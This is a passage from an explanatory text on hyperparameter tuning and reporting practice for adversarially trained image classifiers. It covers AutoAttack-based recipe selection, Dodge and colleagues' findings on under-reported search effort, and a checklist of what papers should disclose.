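2. Run AutoAttack on the validation images for the best few trials of each network, and choose the recipe from those results.
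3. Retrain with the chosen recipe and run AutoAttack once on the test images.

The second stage guards against recipes that do well only under PGD, such as Pang and colleagues' recipe with shortened training attacks. Researchers should also decide in advance how much clean accuracy they will give up, because otherwise they can pick whichever balance of accuracy and robustness favours their own network.

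### What to report when tuning is unaffordable

A paper that did no hyperparameter search can still give readers enough information to judge its comparisons. Dodge and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Of these, 74% reported at least some of their best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. Readers of the other papers could see which recipe performed best but not how much searching had gone into finding it.

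For adversarially trained networks, a useful report would include:

- the origin of each copied setting, and the dataset, architecture and goal for which someone first chose it;
- every setting tried, including informal trials and runs that failed;
- the images and the attack used to choose settings and checkpoints;
- the validation score next to each test score;
- the result of each seed, as well as the average;
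- the results of any sweep, even if it covers only three values of weight decay;
- the trained weights, so that others can test them with stronger attacks.

The conclusion should match this evidence. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) makes the same point about speed-up claims, saying that using transferred settings for the baseline limits a claim's scope but does not invalidate it. For the example above, a paper could state that A scored 3 points below B under a recipe developed for B, that nobody had tuned A, and that the order at the best settings is unknown. To claim that A is the less robust architecture, the paper would need evidence that tuning would raise A's score by less than 3 points more than it would raise B's.
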